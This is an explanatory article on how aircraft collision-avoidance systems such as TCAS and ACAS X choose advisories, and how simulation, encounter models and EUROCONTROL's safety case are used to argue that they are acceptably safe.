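# Assuring collision-avoidance and other safety-critical systems through simulation and failure analysis

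## What do collision-avoidance systems do, and what is a safety case?

An airborne collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one is about to come dangerously close, tells the pilot to climb, descend, or refrain from one or the other. Large airliners must carry one, usually TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which follows rules that engineers wrote in the 1980s and have revised several times since. ACAS X, a newer family of systems, instead uses a table of numbers that a computer calculates in advance. A safety case for such a system is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

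Much of that evidence comes from simulation because real collisions are too rare to learn from. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so that is one collision every eight or nine years. At that rate, a flight trial would need longer to record enough collisions to compare two designs than either design would stay in use.

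### The last of three layers

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air transport, divides collision prevention into three layers, described in EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). In the first, planning, airspace designers keep streams of traffic apart, for instance by giving eastbound flights odd altitudes and westbound flights even ones. In the second, air traffic controllers keep individual aircraft apart, normally by three to five miles horizontally or 1,000 ft vertically. The third, collision avoidance, is for conflicts that planning and control have both failed to remove, and it operates mostly in the final minute before the aircraft would meet.

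TCAS gets its information from transponders, the radio units that answer interrogations from radars and other aircraft. It uses no data from the controller's equipment, so a mistake on the ground does not carry over into the cockpit warning. But because it depends on transponders, TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working one.

The crew may get two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory alerts the pilots to the other aircraft, called the intruder, and gives them time to look for it. A resolution advisory (RA) is an instruction about vertical speed, such as "climb" or "level off". TCAS never advises a turn, because it measures an intruder's bearing too coarsely to choose between left and right. Some ACAS X variants for drones do advise turns. The rule now in force in the European Union (2025) accepts either version 7.1 of the TCAS logic or ACAS Xa, the variant for airliners, and exempts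 unmanned aircraft from having to carry a collision-avoidance system.

### How TCAS chooses an advisory

About once a second, TCAS measures the distance to each intruder and how fast that distance is shrinking. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left until the closest point of approach, if both aircraft keep flying in a straight line. Two jets 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds. If the time falls below a threshold, and a similar test on altitude also passes, TCAS issues an RA. The threshold rises with height, from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 seconds at cruising altitude. TCAS also uses a minimum distance, because an intruder closing very slowly could otherwise get near without the time ever falling below the threshold.

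TCAS then chooses whether the aircraft should climb or descend. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the logic projects one standard climb and one standard descent. Each projection allows five seconds for the pilot to react, then accelerates the aircraft at a quarter of the force of gravity until it reaches 1,500 ft per minute. Both assume that the intruder continues in a straight line. TCAS normally chooses the manoeuvre that leaves more vertical distance at the closest point, though it avoids crossing the intruder's altitude when it can get enough distance without doing so. An aircraft in level flight moves about 460 ft vertically this way if it starts 25 seconds before the closest point, but only about 210 ft if it starts 15 seconds before.

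Once TCAS has chosen a direction, it selects the weakest advisory that still gives the required vertical distance, which ranges from 300 to 700 ft depending on altitude. In Kuchar and Drumm's example, an aircraft is descending at 1,000 ft per minute and needs 400 ft. Of five candidate advisories, the weakest that achieves this is to slow the descent to 500 ft per minute, so TCAS gives the pilot that instruction. If the intruder had been 100 ft higher, the instruction would have been "don't descend", and at 200 ft higher it would have been "climb". A weaker advisory disturbs the flight less and is less likely to send the aircraft towards other traffic.

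If both aircraft carry the equipment, they exchange messages so that one goes up and the other down. The logic repeats its calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advice.

The logic assumes a single predicted path for each aircraft, but pilots often depart from it. Kuchar and Drumm examined eight months of climb advisories recorded around Boston in 2005 and 2006, and found that only 13% of pilots' responses were as prompt and vigorous as the logic assumes. In 24% of cases the pilot moved the opposite way, sometimes because the other aircraft was already in sight. Engineers have added many special rules to cope with such departures and with sensor errors. These rules interact, so the effect of changing any one of them is hard to predict.

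### How ACAS X replaces the rules with a table

ACAS X starts from a range of possible futures, each with a probability. Its designers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated choice in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. The model has four ingredients:

- The states are the possible situations. For vertical advice, five quantities define a state: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advisory already in force, and the time until the two lose horizontal separation.
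- The actions are the available RAs, plus the option of saying nothing.
- The transitions give the probability of each next state. The intruder accelerates at random, and the pilot's reaction time is random too.
- The costs express what the designers want to avoid. A near collision costs a great deal. Issuing an advisory costs a little, and so does strengthening or reversing one.

The last quantity in the state is a single countdown that replaces all of the horizontal geometry. This simplification keeps the table small enough to compute.

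Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, show how a computer fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of possible collision, a technique called dynamic programming. At that moment the costs are known. One step earlier, the cost of taking action *a* in state *s* is the immediate cost of the action plus the average cost of the states it may lead to:

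Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here C is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to the next state s′, and V(s′) is the cost of the best action available there. The sum runs over all possible next states.

A small example with made-up round numbers shows one such step. Divide the difference in altitude into blocks, and let the aircraft meet the intruder if it ends in the same block. A near collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 10. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its block with probability 0.8 and drifts one block up or one block down with probability 0.1 each. Told to climb, it rises one block with probability 0.7, rises two with probability 0.15, and fails to move in time with probability 0.15. Descending is the mirror image. One step before the possible collision, the costs are:

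| Position relative to intruder | No advisory | Climb | Descend | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks above | 0 | 10 | 160 | No advisory |
| One block above | 100 | 10 | 710 | Climb |
| Level | 800 | 160 | 160 | Climb or descend |

In the middle row, doing nothing carries a 0.1 chance of drifting into the intruder, so its expected penalty is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. Climbing removes that chance and leaves only the penalty of 10 for the advisory. Descending has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 710, because the aircraft would have a 0.7 chance of dropping into the intruder's block.

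The lowest value in each row now becomes the known cost for the step before. Two steps out and two blocks above, staying silent costs 0.1 × 10 = 1, which reflects the small chance that an advisory will still be needed. Climbing at once would cost 10, so waiting is better.

The real calculation differs mainly in size. Kochenderfer and colleagues put it at up to 10 million states, yet a single thread on a 2012 desktop computer finished it in about ten minutes, and the table took up about 300 megabytes. Because the calculation works backwards, each step needs only the results of the one after it, which avoids the infeasible task of listing every possible path through the encounter.

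Some of the resulting advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. TCAS has no built-in delay for cases where the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, but the best action then may be to wait before telling the pilot to climb or descend. It is not yet clear which aircraft will end up higher, so an early choice could be wrong and the pilot would then have to reverse.

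In flight, the system must also allow for uncertainty about where the aircraft are. It uses sensor readings to estimate a set of possible states and the probability of each, then averages the table's costs, weighted by those probabilities. In the small example, suppose the aircraft is level with the intruder with probability 0.6 and one block above with probability 0.4. The average cost of saying nothing is then 0.6 × 800 + 0.4 × 100 = 520, compared with 380 for descending and 100 for climbing. The system therefore advises climbing, even though the table on its own shows a tie for an aircraft that is exactly level. Further costs, added during the flight, discourage actions such as descending close to the ground.

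The finished system always gives the same advice for the same inputs, even though its design uses probabilities. Manufacturers can install a new version by loading a new table, and researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less memory.

### What the simulations count

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) defines a simulation as repeatedly drawing the next state from a model until the episode ends. Each simulation produces one possible history of an encounter. To test a collision-avoidance system, analysts simulate a very large number of encounters and count how many end badly.

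They count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and less than 100 ft apart vertically at the same moment. Counting actual collisions would require the shape, size and attitude of both aircraft, whereas for an NMAC the simulator can treat each aircraft as a point. NMACs are also more frequent than collisions, so a given number of runs yields more of them. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is a collision. The dimensions suit aircraft with people on board, and some researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones.

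The usual measure of benefit is the risk ratio, the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it. Analysts run each encounter twice from the same starting conditions, once with the system and once without. Suppose 200 encounters in a set end in an NMAC when no aircraft has the system. With it, 8 of those 200 still do, and its advice causes an NMAC in 2 others that would have ended safely. The risk ratio is 10/200, or 0.05.

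EUROCONTROL calls the 8 the unresolved risk and the 2 the induced risk. The distinction matters because an induced collision would kill people who were in no danger until the system intervened. The ratio is relative, so a value of 0.05, close to what European modelling gives for the TCAS logic, means a twentieth of the original risk, whatever that risk was. The ratio for NMACs holds for collisions only if about the same share of NMACs are collisions with the equipment as without it.

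### Missed threats and needless alerts

A system's predictions become less reliable the further ahead it looks, so warning earlier and more often would not necessarily reduce the remaining risk. According to Kuchar and Drumm, TCAS can make accurate decisions only up to 30 to 40 seconds ahead. If it warned earlier than that, many of the aircraft it warned about would have passed safely anyway.

Needless alerts interrupt the crew at busy moments and move aircraft off the paths that controllers expect. Pilots who receive many of them may stop obeying alerts. The Boston recordings contain one RA for every 116 flight hours, far more than the number of real emergencies. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that over four years of monitoring in the United States, about half of all RAs came from aircraft passing each other in good visibility with an intended 500 ft between them, which is a normal and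 legal procedure.

The designers of ACAS X have to express this trade-off in numbers. In the middle row of the small example above, raising the penalty for an advisory from 10 to 150 makes climbing worse than silence, which still has a penalty of 100. The system therefore issues no advisory, leaving a one-in-ten chance of an NMAC. Real tuning involves far smaller probabilities but the same kind of choice, and no calculation can settle it unless somebody decides how many false alarms a prevented collision is worth.

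In the European validation of ACAS Xa, for example, the new logic cut the number of RAs by about 60% compared with TCAS and also lowered the overall risk, according to EUROCONTROL. But it issued an RA in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS. In all the encounters without an RA, the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety. That is reassuring about the slow encounters that were simulated. Still, an overall average is not enough, because a system can improve in total and still respond less often in one kind of encounter.

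No setting brings the risk to zero. A system that never gave advice would avoid inducing collisions but would also fail to prevent any. Even when the system does give advice, an intruder may turn towards the aircraft too late for any manoeuvre to work. Lee and colleagues give the equivalent on the road, an oncoming car that swerves across at the last moment. In the small example, an aircraft level with the intruder one step before the end has a 15% chance of an NMAC even with the best advice available.

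### What a safety case has to argue

Some risk always remains, so a safety case argues that the system is acceptably safe, judged against a level set beforehand. EUROCONTROL produced one for airborne collision avoidance in 2011, after Europe had finished making the equipment compulsory. It set out a structured argument, supported by a safety assessment and outside evidence, and concluded that the equipment substantially reduces the risk of collision, even after accounting for the risk it induces.

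In such arguments, a hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as two aircraft converging after the controller has lost track of one of them. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and the people in it when one or more things go wrong. For example, if an aircraft's transponder drops into standby, TCAS stops protecting that aircraft, and the crew may not notice. The failure condition is the unannounced loss of protection, whatever caused the transponder to go into standby. ACAS Xa warns the crew when this happens.

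A safety case's claim includes the stated use and environment as well as the risk figure. Kuchar and Drumm describe simulations of TCAS on Global Hawk, a large military drone whose pilot sits on the ground and receives the advice after a delay. The risk ratio rose steeply once the delay passed 10 to 15 seconds, particularly at low altitude. A long enough delay could leave the drone at greater risk with TCAS than without it. The logic was the same as on airliners, but an argument that is sound for a pilot in the cockpit who reacts within a few seconds does not support using TCAS on an aircraft flown by remote control.

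## How is the safety argument put together?

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011) is a complete safety argument for one system in one region. ACAS II is the international specification for collision-avoidance equipment on large aircraft, and TCAS was then the only product that met it. The main claim is that operations with this equipment in European airspace are acceptably safe, where "operations" includes people and procedures as well as the device.

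For EUROCONTROL, "acceptably safe" means that the risk of an accident is substantially lower with the equipment than without it, and as low as is reasonably practicable. The first condition covers every kind of accident, because a violent response to an RA can injure passengers even if no collision was likely. The reduction must be substantial because the risk estimates are uncertain, so a small estimated reduction might not be real.

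The claim covers only European airspace because the benefit depends heavily on traffic density and how aircraft tend to meet. Alert rates alone differ widely. European aircraft receive one RA in about 2,160 flight hours, whereas the Boston recordings contain one in 116.

### The four sub-claims

EUROCONTROL draws the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each claim branches into smaller ones until evidence can settle them. A claim holds only if every sub-claim beneath it holds. There are four main sub-claims:

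| Sub-claim | Main evidence | EUROCONTROL's finding |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is safe | Simulation, hazard analysis, expert review | Holds, subject to four open issues |
| Equipment and procedures follow the specification | Check of international rules, flight trials, simulation | Depends on removing contradictions from the rules |
| Service experience shows that operations are safe | Monitoring reports, reconstructed encounters, record of corrected faults | Problems do get corrected, but no direct measure of risk exists |
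| Operations will stay safe | Arrangements for monitoring and for managing changes | Fails for lack of evidence |

The fourth sub-claim failed because nobody had a formal duty to keep monitoring TCAS. The programme that introduced TCAS in Europe had closed in 2006, and the programme that took over the monitoring had also ended by late 2010. EUROCONTROL normally claims that a system is safe "and will remain" so, but it dropped those words from this argument.

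The safety argument depends mostly on the first sub-claim, because the number of collisions TCAS has prevented cannot be determined from experience in service. European aircraft receive about 6,500 RAs a year. Most go to aircraft that are climbing or descending fast and would have levelled off at their assigned altitude anyway. In most of the rest, the two aircraft would have passed at a safe distance. Only a tiny fraction would have collided, and there is too little data to estimate that fraction.

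Part of the safety argument for TCAS also had to be retrospective. Engineers had predicted the system's benefit by simulation, but it had never gone through a modern safety assessment, according to *Safety Case for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Fowler and Thomas, 2012). The team extracted a description of the design from existing documents, derived 25 safety requirements and compared the international rules with them. One requirement is that crews follow a resolution advisory (RA) immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

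The comparison showed that one rule required pilots to follow resolution advisories (RAs), while another contradicted it by leaving them full authority to choose the best way of averting a collision. In the Überlingen collision of 2002, one crew obeyed a controller instead of the RA. EUROCONTROL pointed out that the second rule could reasonably seem to permit that choice.

### How much risk TCAS removes

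EUROCONTROL examines the design in terms of both success (the risk that TCAS removes when it works) and failure (the risk that it adds when it fails or misleads).

Simulation supplies the figures for success in two stages. In the first, which tests the logic, analysts draw encounters from a statistical model based on British and French radar data, then simulate them with and without TCAS, using a model of how pilots respond. The resulting risk ratio is 0.196.

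The second stage uses a contingency tree, which assigns probabilities to influences outside the logic. These include whether the other aircraft reports its altitude, a controller intervenes, the pilot obeys the RA, and the pilot sees the intruder. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that TCAS leaves 10% of the original risk when pilots obey and all of it when they don't, and that 90% obey. The risk ratio is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. If half of the pilots who disobey see the intruder in time and avoid it, the ratio falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14.

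For European airspace, the full calculation gives 0.215, roughly a fivefold reduction in risk. That is only slightly worse than the figure for the logic, even though it allows for missing equipment and human error. The second stage also credits TCAS when a traffic advisory prompts pilots to look and they avoid a collision by eye, which offsets much of the added risk.

These figures vary widely with the airspace and the study. Between 29,000 and 41,000 ft the full ratio is 0.018, because aircraft there manoeuvre less and more of them carry TCAS. The 0.196 for the logic is about four times the 0.05 from more recent European modelling. Carpenter (2004), in *ACAS safety studies*, reports values from 0.01 to 0.3 across studies. The result is very sensitive to the assumed risk without the system and to how often the encounters include geometries that TCAS handles badly, so a risk ratio means little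 without the set of encounters used to calculate it.

### How much risk TCAS adds

On the failure side, EUROCONTROL identifies five hazards:

- TCAS causes another kind of accident, such as a stall.
- TCAS creates a possible collision.
- TCAS fails to resolve a possible collision that already exists.
- TCAS disrupts the controller's work of keeping aircraft apart.
- TCAS puts aircraft into a conflict that did not exist before.

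The hazards differ in how much protection remains after they occur. If TCAS creates a conflict, a controller or TCAS itself may still resolve it. If TCAS creates a possible collision, little protection remains apart from the pilots' lookout and luck, which EUROCONTROL calls "providence".

The team found the causes using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of events that could produce it. The fault tree lists 26 causes that stem from failures of the equipment, the crew or the controller. The contingency tree has no matching entry for 20 of them, including a crew that misunderstands the direction of an RA, so the fivefold reduction leaves them out. EUROCONTROL judges their contribution negligible, given normal standards of equipment design and crew training, but it records the missing calculation as an open issue.

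Omitting these causes affects the estimated size of the benefit more than whether there is one. With a risk ratio of 0.215, the missing causes would have to add more than three-quarters of the original risk to cancel the benefit. At high altitude, where the risk ratio is 0.018, adding 2% of the original risk would more than double the remaining risk.

### How to calculate the risk ratio a system needs

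EUROCONTROL does not require TCAS to reach a particular risk ratio. European policy forbids counting such last-resort systems towards the safety target for air traffic management, so the other layers must meet that target. An international panel once set limits on the collisions that TCAS could leave unresolved or induce. It set the limits aside in 1993 because it judged that they constrained how countries managed their traffic more than how engineers designed the equipment. Carpenter notes that TCAS did not meet the limits then and still did not in 2004.

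Drones need a firmer number, because they have no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft. Their detect-and-avoid systems, which find other traffic and help the remote pilot keep clear of it, have to make up for this. The calculation is a division:

required risk ratio = tolerable collision rate ÷ collision rate without the system

The lower figure depends on how often a drone meets another aircraft and how often such a meeting would end in a collision if nobody acted. *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data*, a NASA analysis, estimates the first of these for US airspace. It combines 21 days of radar tracks from 2012 with about 20,000 simulated drone flights, on missions such as air taxi and fire monitoring. An encounter begins when two aircraft are within 2,000 ft of each other vertically and roughly 100 seconds from coming within 4,000 ft horizontally.

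The simulated drones fly about 26,000 hours a day, or 9.5 million a year. Suppose, using made-up rates, that a drone has one encounter every 100 flight hours and one encounter in 10,000 would end in a collision. That is one collision per million flight hours, or nine or ten a year. If the regulator will tolerate one per 10 million hours, about one a year, the required risk ratio is 0.1.

The required ratio changes with each input. If traffic growth doubles the frequency of encounters, the system needs a ratio of 0.05. If another protection already halves the risk, 0.2 is enough, but only if the two protections fail independently. Real protections often share parts. For example, controllers and TCAS both depend on the aircraft's transponder, and EUROCONTROL cites the 2006 mid-air collision over Brazil as a case in which this shared dependence mattered.

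### From a standard to an installed system

ACAS Xa must pass several stages of approval before an airline can use it. The first is a minimum performance standard, which RTCA, a US non-profit organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish. Many avionics standards state how well a device must perform and leave the design to the manufacturer. The standards for TCAS and ACAS Xa also prescribe the logic, including the table of costs in ACAS Xa, because equipment from different manufacturers has to agree on which aircraft climbs. The simulation results also apply to a product only if it gives the same advice as the simulated logic.

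People outside the design team then evaluate the system. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for air traffic research, set up its own framework for deciding whether ACAS Xa was acceptable in Europe. Its analysts generated a very large set of encounters from a statistical model. The 60% fall in RAs described earlier comes from this validation.

The third stage is a technical standard order, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sets the minimum standard for a type of equipment. A manufacturer that shows compliance may then produce it. *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes simulations that support such an order for drones. The final test cases use the minimum performance that the standard allows, which may be worse than that of typical equipment in typical conditions. This is sensible because the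 order will admit any product that meets the minimum. The simulations also tested the requirements themselves. For instance, they supported a rule that allows the link between pilot and drone to drop out for up to three seconds.

Installing the equipment requires a separate approval from producing it. The installation approval covers how the equipment works with a particular aircraft's displays, antennas and other warnings, and whether the aircraft can perform the manoeuvres. False alerts matter as well as missed ones. In a reply to industry comments on TCAS equipment, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, agreed that a false alert is less critical than a misleading RA. It still applied the same failure probability to both, because frequent false alerts would reduce crews' confidence in the system.

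### What flight tests and service experience add

A simulation can run the collision-avoidance logic through millions of encounters, but it does not prove that the equipment works in real time, with real antennas and weather. To show that, EUROCONTROL relies on flight trials in Britain and the United States, certification trials, and a limited installation programme involving Northwest Airlines.

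Such trials cannot measure a very small risk. A system that handled 300 scripted encounters without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 100. The trials are instead useful for checking assumptions built into the simulations, such as whether the equipment tracks intruders reliably.

Longer use reveals problems that scripted tests don't include. After a first round of standardisation, TCAS went through an operational evaluation from 1989 to 1993. According to Carpenter, about once a month two equipped aircraft came dangerously close after one pilot followed the RA and the other followed the controller. This looked like pilot error until theoretical analysis showed that the same thing could happen when both pilots obeyed their RAs. Engineers changed the logic, and the United States made the new version compulsory.

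Each such change requires new simulations. Katz and colleagues point out that even small changes to TCAS need extensive analysis before approval. With ACAS X, designers adjust the costs, compute a new table and simulate again. Computing the table is quick, so most of the work is simulating the result and deciding whether it is acceptable. Changes to approved versions go through this process too. In 2022, EUROCONTROL issued a separate validation report for a single proposed change to ACAS Xa.

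An approved change can take even longer to reach aircraft. The investigation of the Überlingen collision showed the need for better logic for reversing an RA when one aircraft does not comply, which version 7.1 of TCAS contains. EASA's *CRD to NPA 2010-03* (2010), a set of replies to comments on a proposed rule, concluded that voluntary upgrades would bring only limited safety gains. The European Union made the upgrade compulsory and gave existing aircraft until December 2015, more than 13 years after the accident.

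### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason why a safety argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose makers claim it can fly safely in the current wind. The claim fails if the drone meets unexpected wind shear higher up. Engineers use fault trees to find events that could cause an accident, but they look for defeaters to find weaknesses in the argument, such as a false assumption or missing evidence.

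Gohar and colleagues found that teams record defeaters inconsistently, so later reviewers often cannot tell who raised a doubt or why the team dismissed it. From 46 papers they derived 16 criteria for a good record and arranged them on a card under six questions.

EUROCONTROL's safety case predates the cards but contains a good example. A 2007 workshop report stated that only one RA in a million prevents a collision. A card for this defeater might read as follows:

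| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the challenge? | TCAS may prevent far fewer collisions than the simulations suggest |
| Who raised it? | The team preparing the safety case |
| When? | During drafting, with TCAS already in service |
| Where does it apply? | The sub-claim about service experience in Europe |
| Why does it matter? | At 6,500 RAs a year, TCAS would prevent one collision in about 150 years, and it had already contributed to one |
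| How did the team deal with it? | It investigated the figure, found that it was purely illustrative, and closed the issue |

The last entry removes the challenge but does not provide a better figure. A card should record this gap as a remaining uncertainty so that a later reviewer does not mistake a closed issue for a measured benefit.

So far Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies, and trials with other users are still to come. They warn that poor records make it possible to game an audit and create false confidence. A team could, for example, fill in many cards for doubts it can easily answer.

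### Does a safety case collect only favourable evidence?

Critics can object that the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and so look for evidence that supports it. That objection is somewhat justified here, because EUROCONTROL managed the introduction of TCAS in Europe, and the manager of its TCAS programme was one of the three people who prepared the case.

EUROCONTROL addresses this by separating the argument from the evidence. The team first listed everything that would have to be true for the claim to hold, whether or not it had supporting evidence. It then compared the list with the available evidence to find the gaps. This worked for the fourth sub-claim, which concerns the future. A team that started from the available evidence could have left it out.

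Unfavourable evidence has also changed designs and analyses. In the late 1980s, engineers modified the TCAS logic because simulations based on real radar encounters seemed to contradict optimistic studies by MITRE, a US research organisation. Serres and colleagues added simulations of drones with a single working sensor after feedback from the RTCA committee that reviewed their report.

The reply leaves open who decides when the evidence is good enough. Four outside experts reviewed the EUROCONTROL case. Two of them, including Carpenter, worked for QinetiQ, a British defence research company that had produced some of the simulation results. Both had also written earlier studies that the model of pilot responses drew on, so they knew the subject well but were partly reviewing their own work.

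The simulation models had no documented, formal validation. EUROCONTROL accepted them because organisations with expertise in the field had developed them over many years, with peer review and some comparison with real encounters. These are reasons to trust the models' developers, but they do not show how far the calculated risk ratio could be from the true value.

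## Where do the simulated encounters come from?

Recordings of real traffic contain too few dangerous encounters to test a collision-avoidance system, so analysts build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close to one another. They use it to generate as many artificial encounters as they need. Most of the US models come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that also did much of the design work on ACAS X.

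### From radar tracks to a model

For MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008), analysts collected nine months of data from more than 120 sensors across the United States. In such work, a computer searches the tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close and measures each pair's altitudes, speeds, turn rates, vertical speeds and miss distances. More data followed. A later version drew on 5.8 million encounters from 180 radars, according to Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*

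The computer then divides each quantity into ranges and counts how often the values occur together. It cannot usefully count every combination, because ten quantities with five ranges each have nearly 10 million combinations, and most would never appear in the data. A Bayesian network avoids this problem. It is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others, with a table of probabilities for each quantity. If none of the ten depends directly on more than two others, the tables contain at most 1,250 numbers.

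The model uses one network for the starting situation and another, called a dynamic Bayesian network, for the probability of each change in motion from one second to the next. If an aircraft in level flight has a 1% chance each second of starting to climb or descend, the probability that it stays level for a whole minute is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55.

To generate an encounter, the computer picks a starting situation at random, following the arrows so that it chooses each quantity based on the ones it depends on. It then picks the motion at random, second by second, and positions the two tracks so that the aircraft pass at the chosen distance. The resulting encounter resembles real ones, though it probably never happened.

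### Why the arrows matter

A toy network with three quantities shows what goes wrong if an analyst leaves the arrows out. The quantities are whether the encounter is at low altitude, whether an aircraft is changing its vertical speed, and whether it is turning. Arrows run from altitude to the other two, because aircraft near airports manoeuvre more. The numbers are made up:

| | Low altitude | High altitude |
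|---|---|---|
| Share of all encounters | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of changing vertical speed | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Probability of turning | 0.4 | 0.05 |

Low-altitude encounters with both manoeuvres make up 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12%, of all encounters. Without the arrows, the analyst would use the overall averages, 0.35 for changing vertical speed and 0.225 for turning, and get only 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.225, or 3.9%. The analyst would also get 3.9% for high-altitude encounters with both manoeuvres, about 16 times their true share.

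Now suppose a collision-avoidance system fails in one in 100 of the low-altitude combinations and nowhere else. The true failure rate is 12 in 10,000 encounters, but the simulation would give about 4. Each quantity would look right on its own, so checking the separate averages would not reveal the mistake.

Real systems have trouble with such combinations. In Stroeve's simulations, TCAS and ACAS Xa resolved practically every encounter between aircraft on straight tracks, provided both pilots followed their RAs. Both systems failed most often when encounters combined turns with changes in vertical speed.

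### Encounters with and without a controller

The paths of the two aircraft in an encounter may also depend on each other. For example, a controller may stop one aircraft's climb 1,000 ft below the other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airspace Encounter Models Overview* calls such encounters correlated and names air traffic control as one of the main causes. A single network then has to describe both aircraft. The laboratory uses its correlated model when both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with a controller.

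Other aircraft come close by chance, with nobody directing either of them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* (2008) covers aircraft flying under visual rules, which may not be in contact with a controller. Analysts can model these aircraft one at a time, draw two tracks independently and bring them together in a separate step. This makes every recorded track useful, even if the aircraft never came near another. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2009) used more than 96,000 tracks to build nine more models for ultralights, gliders, balloons and airships.

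The wrong kind of model would distort the results. Independently drawn tracks would seldom include two airliners levelling off 1,000 ft apart, which EUROCONTROL identifies as the main cause of unwanted RAs in Europe. A simulation without such encounters would make a system look less prone to needless alerts than it is.

### Aircraft with no traffic to record

New types of aircraft need approval before there is enough traffic to model. One solution is to use models of existing aircraft. *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* notes that the developers of ACAS Xu, the variant for large drones, used models of aircraft with pilots on board because they lacked enough radar data on drones. These models are reasonable for the intruder, which will often have a pilot on board, but less suitable for the drone's own path, since drones fly different missions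 at different speeds.

Simulated encounters can also be built by working out where the aircraft would have reason to fly. For small commercial drones, MIT Lincoln Laboratory generates tracks from public maps of infrastructure and other places that drones commonly survey. For hobby drones, researchers trained a neural network on flight logs that owners uploaded to a website. The logs record real flights, but only from owners who chose to share them. For air taxis, a computer samples features of a take-off or landing and calculates a track that fits them.

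None of these methods shows how the new aircraft will meet other traffic. The Lincoln Laboratory overview assumes that encounters with small drones are uncorrelated, because no traffic management service for them was operating widely in October 2019. Such a service could make these encounters correlated, as a controller does. The overview does not define the type of encounter for any pairing that involves an air taxi.

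### The European model

To validate ACAS Xa, EUROCONTROL used a model called CREME, which adapts Lincoln Laboratory's correlated model to European traffic. Its data come from more than 12 million flight hours in nine countries, mostly in 2015 and 2016, and contain about 1.6 million encounters that might have set off a safety alert in the air or on the ground. Only 22,876 of these met the criteria, such as passing within half a nautical mile horizontally, for the version of CREME used to estimate risk.

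The computer then draws new encounters like these but sets the horizontal distance to less than 500 ft, so that each could become an NMAC if the aircraft were also close vertically. EUROCONTROL justifies this by arguing that, for aircraft already this close, the exact horizontal distance is a matter of chance. A jet at 480 knots covers half a nautical mile in under four seconds, so a slightly earlier departure could have removed the gap. The vertical distances still vary widely, so the simulation can reveal both induced and unresolved NMACs.

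Some of the recorded aircraft were already following TCAS resolution advisories (RAs). If the model copied their manoeuvres, the simulated aircraft would begin to avoid each other before the system under test had given any advice. EUROCONTROL therefore removed the effect of an RA when the radar data included a message reporting it. Where no message reached the ground, the avoidance manoeuvre stayed in the data as if it were ordinary flying.

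EUROCONTROL checked that the encounters were operationally realistic, that their distributions resembled those of real encounters, and that they gave safety results similar to those from an earlier European model. It also sent samples to Lincoln Laboratory and to Egis Avia, a French consultancy, which ran them in their own simulators. Neither found a serious problem, but they were not fully independent, because Egis Avia had helped to write the modelling tools and Lincoln Laboratory had built the model that CREME adapts.

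Agreement with the earlier model helps catch gross errors but is weak evidence that CREME matches current traffic. EUROCONTROL replaced the earlier model, whose data ended in 2006, because European flying had changed. Controllers at Maastricht reported that cruising at 39,000 ft or above, once exceptional, had become common. Some aircraft were descending more slowly, and more direct routes had left fewer fixed places where conflicts occur.

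CREME will become outdated in the same way. EUROCONTROL says it did not explicitly model future operations. It accepts this because the pandemic had kept traffic in 2022 close to its 2015–2016 level, and because the model includes some variation around the radar recordings. Neither reason applies to new kinds of operation, so EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa in service for risks that the encounters did not include.

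The simulated encounters represent about 30 billion flight hours, some 2,500 times as many as the radars recorded. Drawing more encounters reduces random error in the estimate but adds no information about how aircraft behave. For example, encounters with three or more aircraft were too rare in the recordings for a reliable European model, so EUROCONTROL did not simulate them and relied on tests done for the international standard.

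### Adding imperfect sensors and pilots

An encounter model supplies the paths that aircraft would follow without advice. The simulator must also represent what the system measures and how the pilots respond. Validation studies normally use the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard pilot, who always obeys, starting five seconds after the first RA and 2.5 seconds after any later one. TCAS uses the same first delay and quarter-g acceleration in its projections, so the simulated pilot's response matches the projected one exactly.

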